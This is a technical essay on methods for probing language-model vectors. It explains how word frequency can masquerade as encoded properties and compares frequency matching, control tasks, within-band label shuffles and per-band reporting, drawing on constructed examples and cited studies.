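Matching discarded 600 of the 1,000 nouns, but this only slightly increases the uncertainty of the test result. With 100 nouns in each group, the standard error of the 72.5% accuracy is about 1.9 points. Keeping all 1,000 nouns and averaging the four groups' accuracies with equal weight gives the same 72.5% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The extra nouns hardly help because most of the uncertainty comes from the two scarce groups, which have the same 100 nouns each under both methods. Drawing several matched sets and averaging the results is still worth doing because it reduces the variation from which common nouns are selected, but it doesn't add nouns to the scarce groups.

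The loss of data harms training more, because with only 320 nouns a probe needs a strong weight penalty to keep it from memorising them, and it may then miss a property that it would find with more data. Repeating the scarce items, one of the three corrections in the brain-imaging study, keeps the common ones in the training set. All copies of a noun must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Repetition also adds no new examples, so a hundred nouns repeated four times give the probe only a hundred different ones.

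A second objection is that matching leaves atypical items. Rare concrete and frequent abstract nouns make up a fifth of the original set and half of the matched one. In the grammar task, the sentences that break the link with length include a 22-token list of fears, thoughts and other things that barely nests. A matched score therefore does not estimate how well the probe would do on ordinary text. It also depends on the frequencies at which the classes overlap. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes for a word's identity and its grammatical form were accurate on frequent words and made most of their errors on rare ones. Two matched sets for the same property can give different scores if the classes overlap among common words in one set and rare words in the other, so researchers should compare such scores only within the same frequency range.

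The hardest objection to matching is that frequency and the probed property may be inherently correlated, so matching removes part of what the study is about. Words with many senses, for example, tend to be frequent, and broad terms like "animal" are usually more common than narrow ones like "spaniel". In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) studied the first case in BERT by taking ten sentences for each word and measuring how similar the word's ten vectors were to each other. Words with one sense had more similar vectors than words with several, and similarity fell as the number of senses rose.

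A classifier that used only log frequency could tell words with one sense from words with several 77% of the time, and the best one based on BERT's vectors reached 79%. The test set had 126 words, so the difference is two or three words. When the task was to sort words into four levels of ambiguity, the BERT classifier scored 49% and the frequency classifier 41%, where chance is 25%.

To control for frequency, Garí Soler and Apidianaki split the words into four equal ranges by count. From each range they drew the same number of words at every level of ambiguity, set by the level with the fewest words. This left 240 English words at each level, down from as many as 663. The levels stayed in the same order with smaller gaps between them, and the differences in BERT remained statistically significant in most layers. The French and Spanish models still separated words with one sense from the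 rest, but the finer differences between levels mostly lost significance. The Greek model could no longer put the levels in the right order.

Some of these losses may come from the smaller samples, since each level had only about 160 words in the other three languages, and the study did not compare them with random subsets of the same size. Other losses may be genuine. If words gain senses because people use them a lot, or people use them a lot because they have many senses, then a rare word with seven senses and a very common word with one sense are both unusual. A matched set consists largely of such words, so the models might represent the usual link between frequency and number of senses quite well and still do badly on it.

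Matching preserves the concreteness signal better than erasure does here. Erasing frequency cut the AUROC of the idealised concreteness score from 0.95 to 0.82, while the AUROC stays at 0.95 on matched nouns. Matching loses a signal only if that signal is weaker or absent among words of the same frequency.

Whether that loss is a mistake depends on the claim. If the claim is that the vectors encode the number of senses separately from frequency, the part that matching removes was never evidence for it. Matching is too strict if the claim is only that ambiguous words can be identified from their vectors. The fair comparison is then with the frequency-only baseline on the ordinary test set, where English BERT leads by 2 points on the simple question and 8 on the harder one.

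## Control tasks and what they do not catch

Frequency matching stops a probe from using pretraining frequency as a shortcut, but the probe can still memorise the labels of words that recur in its own training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check that measures this. The same kind of probe is trained on random labels, which it can predict only by memorising words, and its score is subtracted from the score on the real labels. The check is now routine in probing studies, but a probe that uses only frequency easily passes the usual form of it.

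### A random label for every word

A control task keeps the sentences and vectors of the real task and replaces the labels. The researcher draws a random label for each word type and gives it to every occurrence of that word in the training and test data. In a part-of-speech task, for example, "table" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels in pretraining. The probe can learn them, but only by recognising each word and storing its label, so it should score at chance on words that aren't in its training data.

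Hewitt and Liang took their sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags, and their vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo. They drew each word's random tag in proportion to how often the tags occur in the corpus, so that the real and control tasks had about the same mix of labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

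| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer also learned 92.8% of the arbitrary labels, so it could have reached much of its 97.3% by memorising the labels of individual words. The linear probe also memorised labels, but fewer. In running English text, the hundred or so most common words make up about half of all tokens, so a probe can label about half the tokens in a control task correctly by memorising only those words' labels.

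Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the flexible probe much more selective and lowered its score on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

Selectivity can also be negative. In Hewitt and Liang's control task for predicting which word another word depends on, each word type always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity at every training checkpoint of two models for the length of a grammatical dependency and its depth in the sentence. These properties depend on context, whereas a word's identity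 is easy to read from its vector, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that the vectors came to carry information about them.

### Ranking layers by selectivity

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added a baseline, an untrained network that reads ELMo's input vectors.

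| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes use word identity as a clue to part of speech. The second layer would then hold more of its part-of-speech information in some other form. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language account of the work, notes that the numbers fit this explanation but do not confirm it.

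The caution is justified because the reversal comes entirely from the control task. Between the two layers, accuracy on random labels fell by 6.0 points, while accuracy on real labels also fell slightly. Selectivity can therefore rise from one layer to the next without any gain in information about the property.

This ambiguity affects Aduah and Meyer's (2025) *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, which probed seven models for part of speech in six languages. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and levelled off in the deeper ones, and it was positive throughout for every language except Igbo. Aduah and Meyer note that this fits earlier evidence that grammatical information sits in middle and late layers. But part of the rise could come from word identity becoming harder to read from the representations. Plotting part-of-speech accuracy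 and control accuracy separately would show which one changed.

### A frequency-only probe passes

The constructed noun example contradicts Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity shows that a representation encodes the target property. If each of the 1,000 nouns occurs in several sentences, so that the test nouns also appear in the probe's training data and memorisation is possible, a probe that follows the frequency rule still scores 80%.

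The control task gives each noun a random label regardless of its frequency, so about half of the frequent nouns and half of the rare ones are labeled "concrete". The frequency rule no longer helps, and the probe scores about 50%. Although the probe has no information about concreteness, its selectivity is 30 points, higher than that of the linear probe on ELMo's first layer.

The random labels are unrelated to both concreteness, as intended, and frequency. The accuracy that remains after subtracting the control task's accuracy therefore includes whatever the probe gained from either one.

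Studies of word meaning are exposed to this problem because many properties of meaning vary with frequency. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) trained probes on five semantic tasks, found much lower accuracy on random labels in all five, and concluded that the probes were highly selective. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation for the probes' accuracy, but it does not rule out frequency.

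Some controls with similar names test even less. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffled the training labels but left the test labels unchanged. Even a probe that memorises should score at chance on this control, because the shuffled labels it stored do not carry over to the test data. The control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not a probe's capacity to memorise words.

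A control task also cannot show whether the language model itself has memorised the property word by word. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small models on artificial sentences in which each invented noun went with a fixed shape. A linear probe predicted which of ten shapes went with a noun with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% on shuffled labels. But the models chose correctly between two shapes for a new noun only 50 to 52% of the time, so they had stored the pairs without learning that nouns go with shapes.

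### Shuffling labels within frequency bands

The fix is to draw random labels that preserve the link between label and frequency. The procedure differs from an ordinary control task in the first two steps.

1. Divide the word types into bands by log pretraining count.
2. Within each band, shuffle the real labels among the types. A word with several labels, such as "run", enters with its most common one.
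3. Give every occurrence of a type its new label, in training and test data alike.
4. Train the probe with the same settings as on the real task, and subtract its accuracy. Repeat with new shuffles and average.

In the noun example, 400 of the 500 frequent nouns and 100 of the 500 rare nouns are still labeled concrete after the shuffle, but which ones get that label is random. The frequency-only probe scores 80% on the control task too, so its selectivity is zero.

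Because a word keeps its new label wherever it occurs, this control also measures memorisation. The table compares it with the ordinary control for four hypothetical probes. Two memorise the labels of 40% of the nouns. The last uses the idealised vectors from the discussion of matching, which encode both frequency and concreteness.

| What the probe uses | Real task | Ordinary control | Selectivity | Control within bands | Selectivity |
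|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 80% | 50% | 30 | 80% | 0 |
| Memory, otherwise guesses | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Memory, otherwise frequency | 88% | 70% | 18 | 88% | 0 |
| Frequency and concreteness | 91% | 50% | 41 | 80% | 11 |

The third probe is the most worrying because it scores 88%, beating the frequency-only baseline by 8 points and the ordinary control by 18, despite having no information about concreteness. Only the control within frequency bands reveals the problem.

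The quality effect remains after the repair. In the earlier scenario, the probe scores 87.5% although the rare nouns' vectors contain no information about concreteness. If the vectors also encoded frequency, the probe would still have a selectivity of 7.5 points.

Statisticians call this kind of shuffle a restricted permutation. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) applies it to machine learning and handles several confounders at once by combining their levels into groups such as "young female" and "senior male". A probing study could likewise combine frequency bands with word length. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) uses many shuffles for two separate tests. A real score above the spread of shuffled scores shows that the classifier learned the target, and the average shuffled score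 shows how much it learned from the confounder.

That second reading can go wrong. Split the covariance between one entry h of the vectors and the label Y into two parts:

Cov(h, Y) = average covariance within bands + covariance between the band averages of h and Y

Shuffling labels within bands removes the first part and leaves the second. If h encodes concreteness perfectly and the vectors do not encode frequency itself, the band averages of h still differ, because 80% of the frequent nouns are concrete and only 20% of the rare ones are. A probe that reads h predicts 68% of the shuffled labels correctly, because 68% of the nouns keep their true label (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A researcher would wrongly conclude that frequency gives the probe 18 points of accuracy.

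*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) makes this objection in general terms: a classifier can still learn the real signal from labels shuffled in this way, which exaggerates the confounding. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) finds that the method can give biased estimates of a confounder's influence. For probing, the error is conservative, because it lowers the selectivity of a good probe and does not raise that of a probe that reads only frequency. The error matters less when frequency can be read from the vectors, as it can from most, because the control probe then doesn't need concreteness as a stand-in for frequency. A regression from the vectors to log count shows whether it can.

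Errors in the counts have the opposite effect. If the counts put one noun in ten in the wrong band, equally often in every group, a probe that uses true frequency predicts only 69% of the shuffled labels but still scores 80% on the real task, so it appears to have a selectivity of 11 points. The same errors gave this probe a false lead of 6 points over the frequency-only baseline, so the control is more sensitive to bad counts.

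Wide bands leave frequency differences between the classes, as matching does. A very narrow band may contain words from only one class, in which case the shuffle changes nothing and selectivity in that band is zero whatever the vectors encode. A single word can also dominate a band. "The" makes up about one in twenty English tokens, so in a part-of-speech task the control score depends noticeably on which label "the" happens to get.

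### Controls for position

The closest existing example of this design controls for position instead of frequency. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) stored a model's hidden vector at every token while it reasoned step by step. They then inserted each vector into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether that run produced the right answer. Linear probes learned to predict the label. But vectors from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning.

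Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls on 25 tasks. The first assigns one random label to each position, as Hewitt and Liang's control does for each word. The second shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves that position's success rate. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
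|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The middle column shows how well a probe can identify positions when doing so helps it predict the labels. The last column shows how much position helps with the actual labels. For the LLaMA probe, this is about 0.05 of its 0.34 margin over guessing. Probes can recognise position fairly well, but the success rate varies too little along the chain for position to explain their scores. The real probe beat the second control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though barely on a set of questions about causes, where Qwen's probe reached only 0.524.

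Only the second control is relevant to the frequency shortcut. A probe may identify a word's frequency very precisely but gain little from it if the classes hardly differ in frequency.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) solves the same problem for models that track a changing quantity through a sequence, such as whether the count so far is odd or even. Its control swaps each sequence's full list of correct labels with another's, so the mix of labels at each position stays the same. Over ten shuffles and three training runs, the control probes were only as accurate as predictions from position alone, scoring 50% on the odd-or-even task and 24% on a task about nested brackets. The real probes scored 99.97% or more on both.

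### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines but reject control tasks. They point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in training or, for a new word, the most common label. They also object that a control task gives each word a single label, while "love" in English is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the task doesn't resemble language. And they ask why memorisation should count against a probe, given that people learn words largely by memorising them.

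These points reflect a disagreement about what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate how much information the vectors contain about a property, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate. Choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorising. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their flexible probe mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals more often than their linear probe did. They suspected that the flexible probe combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names into a distinction that the vectors don't make. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the flexible probe was more accurate overall, so the more selective linear probe would mislead more often.

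The objection holds for claims that a property is decodable, but it is weaker for claims that the vectors encode the property in an accessible form, because any vector that identifies its word would then count as doing so. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the aim of measuring accessibility, which they call ease of extraction, and leave it for others to define.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies that the two sides are closer than they look, because selectivity and the information gain that Pimentel and colleagues prefer have very similar errors when both use the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. The experiments offer thin support. Selectivity measured by accuracy had a rank correlation with information gain of 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. The paper calls this on par with the correlation between accuracy and loss within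 either criterion, which was also low, between 0.06 and 0.18. These results may be more useful as evidence that accuracy and loss rank probes quite differently.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a more awkward result in *Probing via Prompting*. They wrote each item as a prompt to the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained only a list of vectors, placed before the prompt to steer the model towards naming the label, instead of a separate probe. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

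| Method | Trained: part of speech | Trained: control | Difference | Random: part of speech | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods on selectivity but best on the random-model check, where it barely beats always naming the most common tag (12.58%) and so seems to learn little on its own. Li and colleagues conclude that the control task rests on the false assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. If that were true, control-task scores would not depend on the model's weights, but they fall sharply when the weights are random.

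Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task is too strong. The labels are arbitrary, but the probe can learn them only if the vectors distinguish one word from another. Their comparison of ELMo's layers depends on this, since it uses the control score to judge how easily a probe can read word identity from each layer. The GPT-2 result therefore undermines selectivity as a measure of the probe alone, but not as a measure of the probe and vectors together.

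A low score on the random-model check may not mean that the method can't memorise. The trained prompt vectors work through GPT-2's layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that random layers may stop them from working, so a low score could reflect that failure instead. The method can memorise with the trained model, where it assigned the right arbitrary tag to 74% of the tokens.

### Words the probe has not seen

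Researchers can also measure memorisation with the real labels, by comparing words that appeared in the probe's training data with words that did not. The two groups need similar frequencies, or the quality effect will distort the comparison. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) builds such groups by splitting the training sentences at random into two halves and training the probe on the first. "Seen" words occur only in the first half, and "unseen" words only in the second. Because the split is random, the two groups have similar frequencies.

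The method provides little information about common words, because a word that occurs in n training sentences has a chance of about (1/2)ⁿ of appearing only in the second half. That chance is one in eight for three sentences and about one in a thousand for ten.

One study compared a probe's performance on seen and unseen words in a Czech-to-English translation model, with part of speech as the target. A probe on the model's input vectors scored 24 points higher on seen words after training on 50 sentences, and 4 points higher with the full training set. On contextual vectors, the gap never exceeded 5 points, and it disappeared only for a linear probe with the most training data. This fits the ELMo result, in which word identity was harder to read from the higher layer.

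Other studies train and test on entirely different words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count the letters in a word, argues that control tasks don't apply to this design, because stored labels are of no use on new words. This is right about memorisation, but a frequency-only probe needs no stored words. In the noun example it scores 80% on both seen and unseen nouns, so neither a seen-unseen comparison nor a split by word reveals it. A letter-count probe may well be able to use frequency too, since longer words tend to be rarer and to contain more of any given letter. The control within bands still works here, because the frequency rule carries over to new words.

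The ordinary control can even mislead when training and test data share no items. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* scores some of its tasks by R², the share of variation that a probe explains, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The control probes in this design had negative R² throughout, so subtracting their scores raised the selectivity above the real probe's score. Such a study should report the real probe's score.

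### Untrained models and input vectors

Probing a copy of the model with random weights shows what a probe can achieve without anything the model learned. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), probes on untrained networks tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones, because random layers preserve each word's identity and the probe can memorize which tag goes with it. Probes on the trained networks did clearly better only when they had fewer training examples. General rules take fewer examples to learn than long lists of words, so testing a probe at several training sizes is an easy additional check.

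Aduah and Meyer used untrained models where control tasks were unsuitable. Names of people and places can span several words, so it is unclear which unit should get the random label, and news topics belong to whole articles rather than to single words. For names, they subtracted the score on a randomly reset copy of each model, and the trained models scored higher in every layer and language. For topics, they used an untrained network as the baseline, and in Luganda some layers scored below it, which they could not explain.

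Comparison with an untrained model does not control for pretraining frequency, because the trained model picks up frequency information during training. On nouns the probe was not trained on, the frequency-only probe scores 80% with the trained model and about 50% with the untrained one. The 30-point gain is again no evidence about concreteness. The untrained model may still carry a small part of the frequency signal, since tokenizers split rare words into more pieces and even random layers can preserve that difference.

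Comparing a later layer with the model's input vectors does catch the shortcut. Input vectors usually encode word frequency too, so the frequency-only probe scores 80% on both, and the later layer shows no gain. Like conditional probing on input vectors, however, the comparison also subtracts some of the evidence for concreteness.

The choice of word vectors for such a comparison changes the result considerably. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with pretrained fastText vectors, which it beat in only five of eleven languages, and with a baseline that it beat in all eleven. This second baseline has one vector per word, which starts out random and is learned only from the probe's training data. For English part of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT left 0.23 bits, fastText 0.39 and the vectors learned from scratch 0.64, so BERT's lead was 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41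 over the vectors learned from scratch. A vector learned from scratch carries no information about a word missing from the probe's training data, not even its frequency, so fastText is the safer baseline when frequency is the concern.

Input vectors can still fail as a control if later layers make frequency easier to decode linearly. A linear probe that uses only frequency would then improve with depth, and the improvement would look like growing information about the property. Fitting the regression for log count at every layer, on the same data as the probe, shows whether frequency becomes easier to decode with depth.

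## Reporting accuracy by frequency band

Frequency matching and control tasks both produce one score for the whole test set, which can hide a failure on rare words. To check for this, a researcher divides the test items into frequency bands and scores the probe in each. Accuracy alone isn't enough to compare the bands, because the mix of classes usually changes from one band to the next.

### Why accuracy can look stable

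In the constructed noun example, the probe gets 430 of the 500 frequent nouns right, or 86%, and the same share of the rare ones. A paper that reported only these two figures could claim that the probe works equally well on frequent and rare words.

Always guessing the larger class gives 80% accuracy in each band. The probe gets 95% of the larger class and 50% of the smaller one right, so its balanced accuracy is 72.5% in both bands, compared with 50% for always guessing the larger class. A results table for this probe should include all of these figures.

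| Band | Concrete nouns | Abstract nouns | Guessing the larger class | Probe accuracy | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 400 | 100 | 80% | 86% | 72.5% (67.5–77.5) |
| Rare | 100 | 400 | 80% | 86% | 72.5% (67.5–77.5) |
| All nouns | 500 | 500 | 50% | 86% | 86% (84–88) |

Balanced accuracy for all nouns together is also 86%, because the probe's ability to separate frequent nouns from rare ones still raises its score. Researchers therefore have to compute balanced accuracy within each band.

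The mix of items can shift even more in real data. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), one kind of wrong answer makes up 94% of the items about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 34% of those about the most-viewed.

Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on the probe's cut-off. For example, with the idealised vectors from the discussion of matching, a probe trained on ordinary nouns is biased towards "concrete" in the frequent band. It classifies 96% of the concrete nouns and 72% of the abstract ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. A cut-off suited to equal classes would raise this to 88%. The AUROC within the band is 0.95 with either cut-off, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Studies should therefore also report AUROC by band. A single AUROC across all bands would again be misleading, because a probe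 that uses only frequency scores 0.80 on the whole noun set but 0.50 within each band.

Frequency may still predict the label within a wide band, so the table needs each band's frequency-only baseline too. Other baselines can also vary by band. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which predicts words from brain recordings instead of a language model's vectors, subtracts the part of each band's gain that word position alone explains. In one set-up, this leaves a gain of 3.7 points for rare words and 5.3 for frequent ones.

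### Choosing the bands

Researchers usually give the bands equal width on a logarithmic scale, for example one band for every factor of ten. In ordinary text, a word's count is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so each tenfold band holds about ten times as many word types as the band above it. A random sample of the vocabulary would therefore consist almost entirely of rare words. One solution is to draw the same number of items from every band. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measures language models' knowledge of entities, sorts the entities by popularity into three groups of exponentially growing size and draws 200 from each.

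Deciles, which split the items into ten groups of equal size, also avoid the problem, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the items. But one decile may cover a hundredfold range of counts and its neighbour a twofold range, so a study that uses deciles should give the range of counts in each.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether language models still prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair when the words are rare. Its three frequency bands cover 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.2 on the Zipf scale, where 3 means one occurrence per million words. The gaps keep the bands distinct but protect only slightly against errors in the counts, since a twofold error can move a word across either gap.

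Frequency counts from different languages are not directly comparable because the corpora differ in size and content. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), which tests models on restoring scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, therefore builds its bands within each language. Researchers should fix the band boundaries before they see the probe's scores, because moving a boundary can create or remove a trend.

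Some studies model the score as a function of frequency instead of using bands. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the preposition "up" from a model's vectors and applied it to "up" in phrases like "pick up". In all four models, the classifier's score fell as the phrase became more frequent, which suggests that models represent common phrases more as units. This approach doesn't require choosing band boundaries and can adjust for a second variable, here how predictable "up" is after the verb. But a straight line through the data can miss a threshold that a table of bands would show.

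### Items per band and confidence intervals

The standard error of balanced accuracy is

SE = ½ √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ )

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies on the two classes and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test items. In each noun band it is 2.6 points, nearly all of it from the 100 nouns in the smaller class. A total of 500 items per band can therefore be reassuring or not. If a probe is 75% accurate on both classes, 250 nouns of each kind give an interval of about ±4 points, while 480 of one and 20 of the other give about ±10.

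The difference in accuracy between two bands is less certain than either band's score. For the two noun bands, the 95% interval on the difference is about ±7 points, so a real gap of five points could easily go undetected.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* prints the number of test items beside each score, so readers can see which scores rest on few items. It groups words by grammatical category, and the relevant frequency is how often each category occurs in the probe's own data. For English, it lists 3,587 singular forms and 52 superlatives. On BERT, the linear probe scores 97.1% on singulars and 75.9% on superlatives, averaged over layers. With 52 items, the score at any one layer is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Chinese plurals have three test items, and several word classes in the English tables have one.

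A probe with a hidden layer scores 93.9% on the same superlatives and 97.4% on singulars, so the linear probe's low score on superlatives doesn't mean that BERT's vectors lack the information. The linear probe may have been trained on too few superlatives to extract it, or the vectors may encode it non-linearly. A low score on a rare band in any probing study could have either explanation.

Researchers can estimate a confidence interval by resampling the test set when a formula is inconvenient, as it is for AUROC. *PARALLAX* (2026), which re-examines probes that detect made-up answers, resamples the test items with replacement 1,000 times, scores the probe on each sample and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. It does not count a high AUROC as reliable if the interval extends below 0.80. The probe stays the same, so the interval leaves out variation from the choice of training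 sample.

When resampling, the researcher should draw whole words with all their sentences, because fifty sentences about "trowel" are not fifty independent tests of rare nouns.

### Averaging over types or tokens

Averaging over word types weights every word equally, while averaging over word tokens weights every occurrence equally. Suppose a band has 1,000 test sentences, of which 510 contain "time" and ten contain each of 49 other nouns. If a probe is always right on "time" and 60% accurate on the other nouns, its accuracy is 80% averaged over tokens and 61% averaged over types.

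*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) counted tokens in English Wikipedia with the tokenizers of four models. The ten most frequent tokens made up 23 to 25% of the text, and all tokens outside the top 1,000 made up 35 to 40%. When accuracy is averaged over running text, those ten tokens therefore get about a quarter of the weight.

Type averages are appropriate for claims about how much of the vocabulary has a property encoded in its vectors, and token averages for claims about how well the probe would work on ordinary text. Researchers can report both, but they should specify which one a headline figure uses.

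Other groupings can also distort a band's average. White and Arase's benchmark covers 67 grammatical constructions. When they plot scores against frequency, they average within each construction and then weight all constructions equally, so a band doesn't look harder just because it contains more sentences with difficult constructions.

### Reading the curve

The shape of the curve of balanced score against frequency limits what a study can claim. A flat curve well above chance is good evidence that the property is readable across the tested frequency range. If the bands are narrow, a probe that reads only frequency could not produce such a curve, because frequency hardly varies within a band.

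*SpanUQ* (2026) reports a nearly flat curve for a probe of about 25 million parameters that marks the uncertain claims in a model's answer. The researchers labeled each claim by sampling 20 more answers and, among those that addressed the claim, taking the share that contradicted it. For biographies written by Qwen3-14B, an open model, they split the results by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views.

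| Monthly page views | Biographies | Claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 |
| Under 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 |

In the training data, the average uncertainty was 0.48 for the least-viewed subjects and 0.16 for the most-viewed, so the probe could have learned popularity as a shortcut. The researchers balanced the test set by uncertainty, and its averages lie between 0.29 and 0.32 in every band, so popularity helps little there. Popularity can't help the probe rank two claims from the same biography, because they share a subject. The probe ranked 94% of these pairs correctly across all its test answers.

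The claims come from only 200 biographies, so the differences between bands are less certain than the number of claims suggests. *SpanUQ* also concludes from the result that the vectors carry the signal for entities outside the model's training data. Page views can't support that conclusion, since someone with a Wikipedia article very probably appeared in the training text.

Flat curves can also hide opposite trends. In White and Arase's tests, which score the models' own preferences instead of probes, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points from the most frequent band to the rarest. The median change was a gain of 0.4 points for contrasts in word form, such as agreement between "this" and its noun, but a loss of 2.7 points for syntax and 2.8 for meaning. Accuracy fell most on sentences that depend on facts about a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object.

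The quality effect predicts that accuracy rises with frequency. But frequent words usually also supply more of the probe's training examples, as *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* points out for its own results, and this could produce the same rise. A researcher can test this by retraining the probe with the same number of examples from each band. If accuracy still rises with frequency, the difference more likely lies in the vectors. Accuracy can also fall with frequency, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' study of BERT.

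Models may also differ most in the rare bands. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), another test of models' preferences between sentences, found that the gap between the best and worst model was up to 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent. If probes behave similarly, comparing layers or models on common words alone would understate how much they differ.

If a probe succeeds only in the top frequency band, the result supports a claim only about common items. The quality-effect scenario for the nouns has this pattern, even though it has the highest overall accuracy of the three scenarios. The pattern would also fit the co-occurrence thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for factual relations.

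Before concluding that the rare items' vectors lack the property, the researcher should train a separate probe on the rare band alone, because a probe trained on all the bands may have learned a direction that works only for common words. If the separate probe also fails, the information may still be present, as with the constellations.

### A familiarity probe across ten popularity bands

The fullest report of probe results by popularity band is Brzezinka's July 2026 preprint, which tests whether a model's vectors show, before the model answers, how familiar a name is. An earlier paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), compared well-known with invented names in Bielik, a family of Polish models. Linear probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Scores that close to the maximum can't show whether one model does better than another,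 or whether the vectors distinguish famous names from obscure ones.

The new study uses 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 300 of each. Brzezinka sorted each group into deciles by a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia and added 60 invented names per group. The invented names match the real ones in number of tokens, so a classifier that sees only token count scores close to chance. Brzezinka asked each of twelve models a one-sentence question such as "Who is X?", and the probe read the vector at the last token of the prompt. Brzezinka trained the probes to separate the three most-viewed deciles from the invented names and scored each name with a probe that had not been trained on it.

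The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's score and log page views among the real names, averaged over the four groups.

| Family | Polish training | Correlation, by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | From pretraining on | 0.35 (1.5B), 0.43 (4.5B), 0.44 (7B), 0.57 (11B) |
| PLLuM | Added to an existing model | 0.29 (4B), 0.36 (8B), 0.28 (12B) |
| Gemma-4 | No Polish focus | 0.09 (4B), 0.09 (12B) |
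| Qwen3 | No Polish focus | 0.08 (1.7B), −0.01 (4B), 0.11 (14B) |

The probe learned to separate famous names from invented ones, so its training data ties the score partly to popularity. All twelve models were treated the same way, though, so this can't explain the differences between families. Size doesn't explain them either, since Qwen3 stays near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

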